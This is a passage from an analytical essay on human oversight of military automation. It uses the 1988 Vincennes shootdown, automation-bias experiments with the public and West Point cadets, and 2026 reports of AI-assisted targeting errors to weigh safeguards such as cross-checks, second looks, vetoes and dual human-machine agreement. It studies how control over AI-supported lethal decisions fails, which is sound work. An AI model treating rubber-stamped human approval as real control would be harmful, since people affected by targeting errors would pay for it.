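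The Pentagon's current leaders want more automation mainly for speed, and their case does not depend on the Vincennes. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions all the way to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new combatant command for autonomous warfare, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The command was still being set up in December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps.

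A second group thinks human judgment is indispensable but needs time and readable displays. Crowe held roughly this view in 1988, when he defended Rogers and asked for a screen that would show whether an aircraft was climbing. The designers of the Navy's TADMUS prototype worked from the same idea, and Gallego's letter applies it to policy. What happened that day supports this view. Carlson, on the Sides, and the officer who called "possible COMAIR" both had the right altitude and judged the aircraft better than the men around Rogers did.

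The evidence that more time would have helped is weaker. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, and his information got worse while he waited. A better display also might not have helped, since the force air-warfare officer said he did not check the read-out he already had.

The third reading is that having a person in the loop means little unless that person can check the machine. Keating (2026) makes this case in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, citing Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Schneider says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She argues that AI makes it easier for an officer to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

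Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that proposed people as targets and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues, however, think early reports that operators had only seconds per decision were probably wrong, and they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders had knowingly set the error rate, and giving each operator more time might not have changed it much.

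Admiral Less was the best example in 1988 of a person who could approve but not check, because he had no live data from the ship when he agreed to the plan to engage. But the case also complicates this reading, because Less and Rogers mostly needed to check what people were telling them, and the machine held the data that would have let them do it.

### The claim that the crew overruled Aegis

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They call this an example of algorithm aversion, in which people discard a machine's output in favor of their own judgment. They cite a 2024 report that Kahn wrote with Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for the claim.

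Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The system held the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, along with a Mode III reply. These data were good evidence that the contact was an airliner, but a person had to put them together.

The crew made several kinds of error. Rogers and the force air-warfare officer relied on spoken reports without checking the data. The identification supervisor trusted his equipment when it showed a stray Mode II reply.

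The tactical information coordinator's behavior comes closest to algorithm aversion. He queried the contact again, received only Mode III, and still believed it was an F-14. But Mode III could not rule out a fighter, so he was not ignoring a clear answer. His reports of a descent may have come from misreading a number rather than from distrusting the computer.

The claim is true in a looser sense, since the crew acted on what their colleagues said even though the system held better data. Evidence of a computer's reliability helps people who wrongly distrust it, but people who never look at its data need a display or procedure that makes them look. Teaching the Vincennes's crew to trust their equipment more might have strengthened their belief in the false Mode II reply.

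### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn, two of the same researchers, had already tested what people do when a machine does give them an answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military airplanes from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an airplane whose features were partly or fully hidden.

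After most answers, participants received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer, and the main measure was how often they changed it.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people too confident in it. Switching after AI advice rose only slightly in harder rounds (by about 3.5 percentage points) and when the AI was described as well tested (by about 1.7 points).

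Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good switches from bad ones and used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the airplane to check the answer.

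| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The predictions in the last row adjust for the cadets' higher practice scores, which could otherwise explain the difference, as well as for age, sex, and background and trust in AI. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them.

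The finding that both groups rejected correct advice equally often is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all their rounds came with AI advice, which suggests that about 520 of the easier rounds had advice. The comparison includes 516 rounds, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer when the AI agreed would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

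The result changes under a rough correction that assumes half of the AI advice was right and people did as well under time pressure as in practice. Correct advice would then have contradicted the cadets about 59 times and the public about 382 times. The cadets would have followed it about 29 of those times and the public about 78, so the cadets would have rejected about half of it and the public about four-fifths. The cadets may therefore have been better at avoiding both errors, but only the original data could settle this.

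Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, during which many people used AI chatbots for the first time. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

Neither experiment reproduces a few minutes of combat. Participants judged one still picture at a time, without a second battle to fight or colleagues shouting reports. The cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points, and no lives were at risk. The design also leaves out the main failure on the Vincennes. The survey showed everyone the advice, so it could measure whether people believed a machine but not whether they would have looked at its data.

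### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces used AI heavily in the war with Iran, above all Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in one Army corps had earlier used Maven to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get.

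Keating notes, citing Bloomberg, that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the attack killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data in the system, though Maven's role is still in question. Palantir later changed the software to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organizations. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio (2026) reported that day, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that witnesses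 had told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

The number of targets alone does not prove that people had too little time to review them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. If one person spent 3 minutes 40 seconds on each target, as long as Rogers had for Flight 655, the list would take about 61 hours, which eight people could cover in one shift. Checking a building properly takes much longer, but a building doesn't move, so staff can often start well before an attack. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system. Anyone who checked the Minab target against the same outdated data would probably have approved it again.

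Two days after the hearing, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described another failure. That spring, during the war, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to Schuler's summary, CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air.

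An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials called off the operation after examining the evidence more closely. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

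The account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The claim that the boarding would have led to war is one source's opinion.

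Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but it depends on whether and how the analyst checked the answer, which is not publicly known. A human check also succeeded, although late, when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and stopped the boarding. Rogers and his adviser never rechecked the altitude. The officials probably had more time, because a ship is much slower than a jet.

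The report's standard format made the error harder to spot, much as the "F-14" label did in 1988. In both cases, people later in the process saw a conclusion in a familiar form but not the weak evidence behind it.

### What could help when time is short

A safeguard on the Vincennes could have caught the false Mode II report, the false report of a descent, or both. The table shows the chance of an attack that a captain would have estimated in each case, using the same assumed multipliers as the calculation of Rogers's decision. A captain who feared losing his ship should fire if that chance is above 47%, and one who expected a hit like the Stark's should fire if it is above 89%.

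| What the safeguard corrects | Starting at 0.7% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| The Mode II report | 6% | 53% | 91% |
| The descent, by showing the climb | 3% | 36% | 83% |
| Both | 0.3% | 5% | 33% |

Correcting the altitude helps more than correcting the IFF reply. It is enough to rule out firing for a captain who starts at 10%, even if he still believes the aircraft is an F-14, but a captain who starts at 50% and fears losing his ship would need both corrections. The second row assumes the crew would have reported a descent anyway. If the F-14 label caused that report, correcting the label early would have removed both errors.

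An automatic cross-check would compare what people enter or say with what the sensors record, and flag contradictions. On the Vincennes, it could have warned at 06:50 that the system had recorded only Mode III from the contact labeled "F-14". This would have been a weak warning, since fighters use Mode III too. A warning that the aircraft was climbing while the crew reported a descent would have been much stronger. But the crew only spoke those reports, so a computer in 1988 could not have compared them with the radar data. Speech recognition could now make that comparison possible.

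Frequent false warnings would lead a crew to ignore the cross-check. A crew might also take the lack of a warning as proof that all was well, which is a form of automation bias. The check also depends on accurate, current data. For Flight 752, it would have compared the operator's report of an approaching aircraft with data from a misaligned radar and found no contradiction. Palantir's change to Maven has the same limit if the system has no newer information to review.

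Under **a required second look**, someone would read one decisive cue from his own screen before the captain fires. On 3 July the right cue was altitude, which would have read more than 12,000 feet when several men believed the aircraft was below 8,000. The check would have exposed their mistaken belief that it was descending, whether the mistake came from stress, swapped numbers or another aircraft's data. At 380 knots, the aircraft would have flown about half a mile during a five-second check.

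But the person checking must look at the right aircraft. Typing the old track number, 4474, while the Navy jet held it could have confirmed the mistake with real data, so he should select the symbol on the screen instead. A crew that relies on one cue may also neglect the others, and an attacker who knows which cue matters can imitate it, for example by climbing. A second check can also repeat the first error. If the Patriot crew had queried the Tornado again, they probably would still have received no reply.

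Rules set in advance let people make part of the decision when they are not in a hurry. One rule might forbid firing at a climbing aircraft in a civil airway unless it does something clearly hostile, such as aiming a fire-control radar at the ship. That rule would have guarded against assuming that an aircraft identified as an F-14 was attacking, a mistake Carlson avoided. But it would not have caught the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending, so it would not have protected the airliner.

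If a rule barred ships from firing on aircraft that flew in an airway and transmitted a civil code, an enemy who learned of it could send a fighter up the airway with that code. Rules set in advance can also go out of date or be too broad, as with the order to mark every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy" and the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. A captain can also break a rule, as Rogers did when he entered Iranian waters.

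Under a human veto, a machine fires unless a person stops it. A veto would have caught none of the crew's errors, because people chose the target and started the attack. It could even have led to an earlier shot, since a machine set to carry out the ship's announced plan would have fired at 20 miles, about 80 seconds before Rogers turned the key. Rogers would have had to act to stop it while he was busy with the boats. Under a veto, distraction lets the missile launch instead of delaying it, as it would if a person had to approve each shot. That helps against a real attack that a crew is too slow to recognize, but it is a serious danger to an airliner.

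Another arrangement would require the person and the machine to agree before the ship could fire a missile. If each wrongly judged 1% of harmless aircraft to be hostile, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.01%. But if each also failed to recognize 5% of real attackers, the ship would fail to fire at almost 10% of them. The protection against false alarms depends on the errors being independent. A computer using only the Vincennes's radar and recorded IFF data might have blocked the shot, but one that accepted the operator's "F-14" label as evidence could have repeated the crew's mistake.
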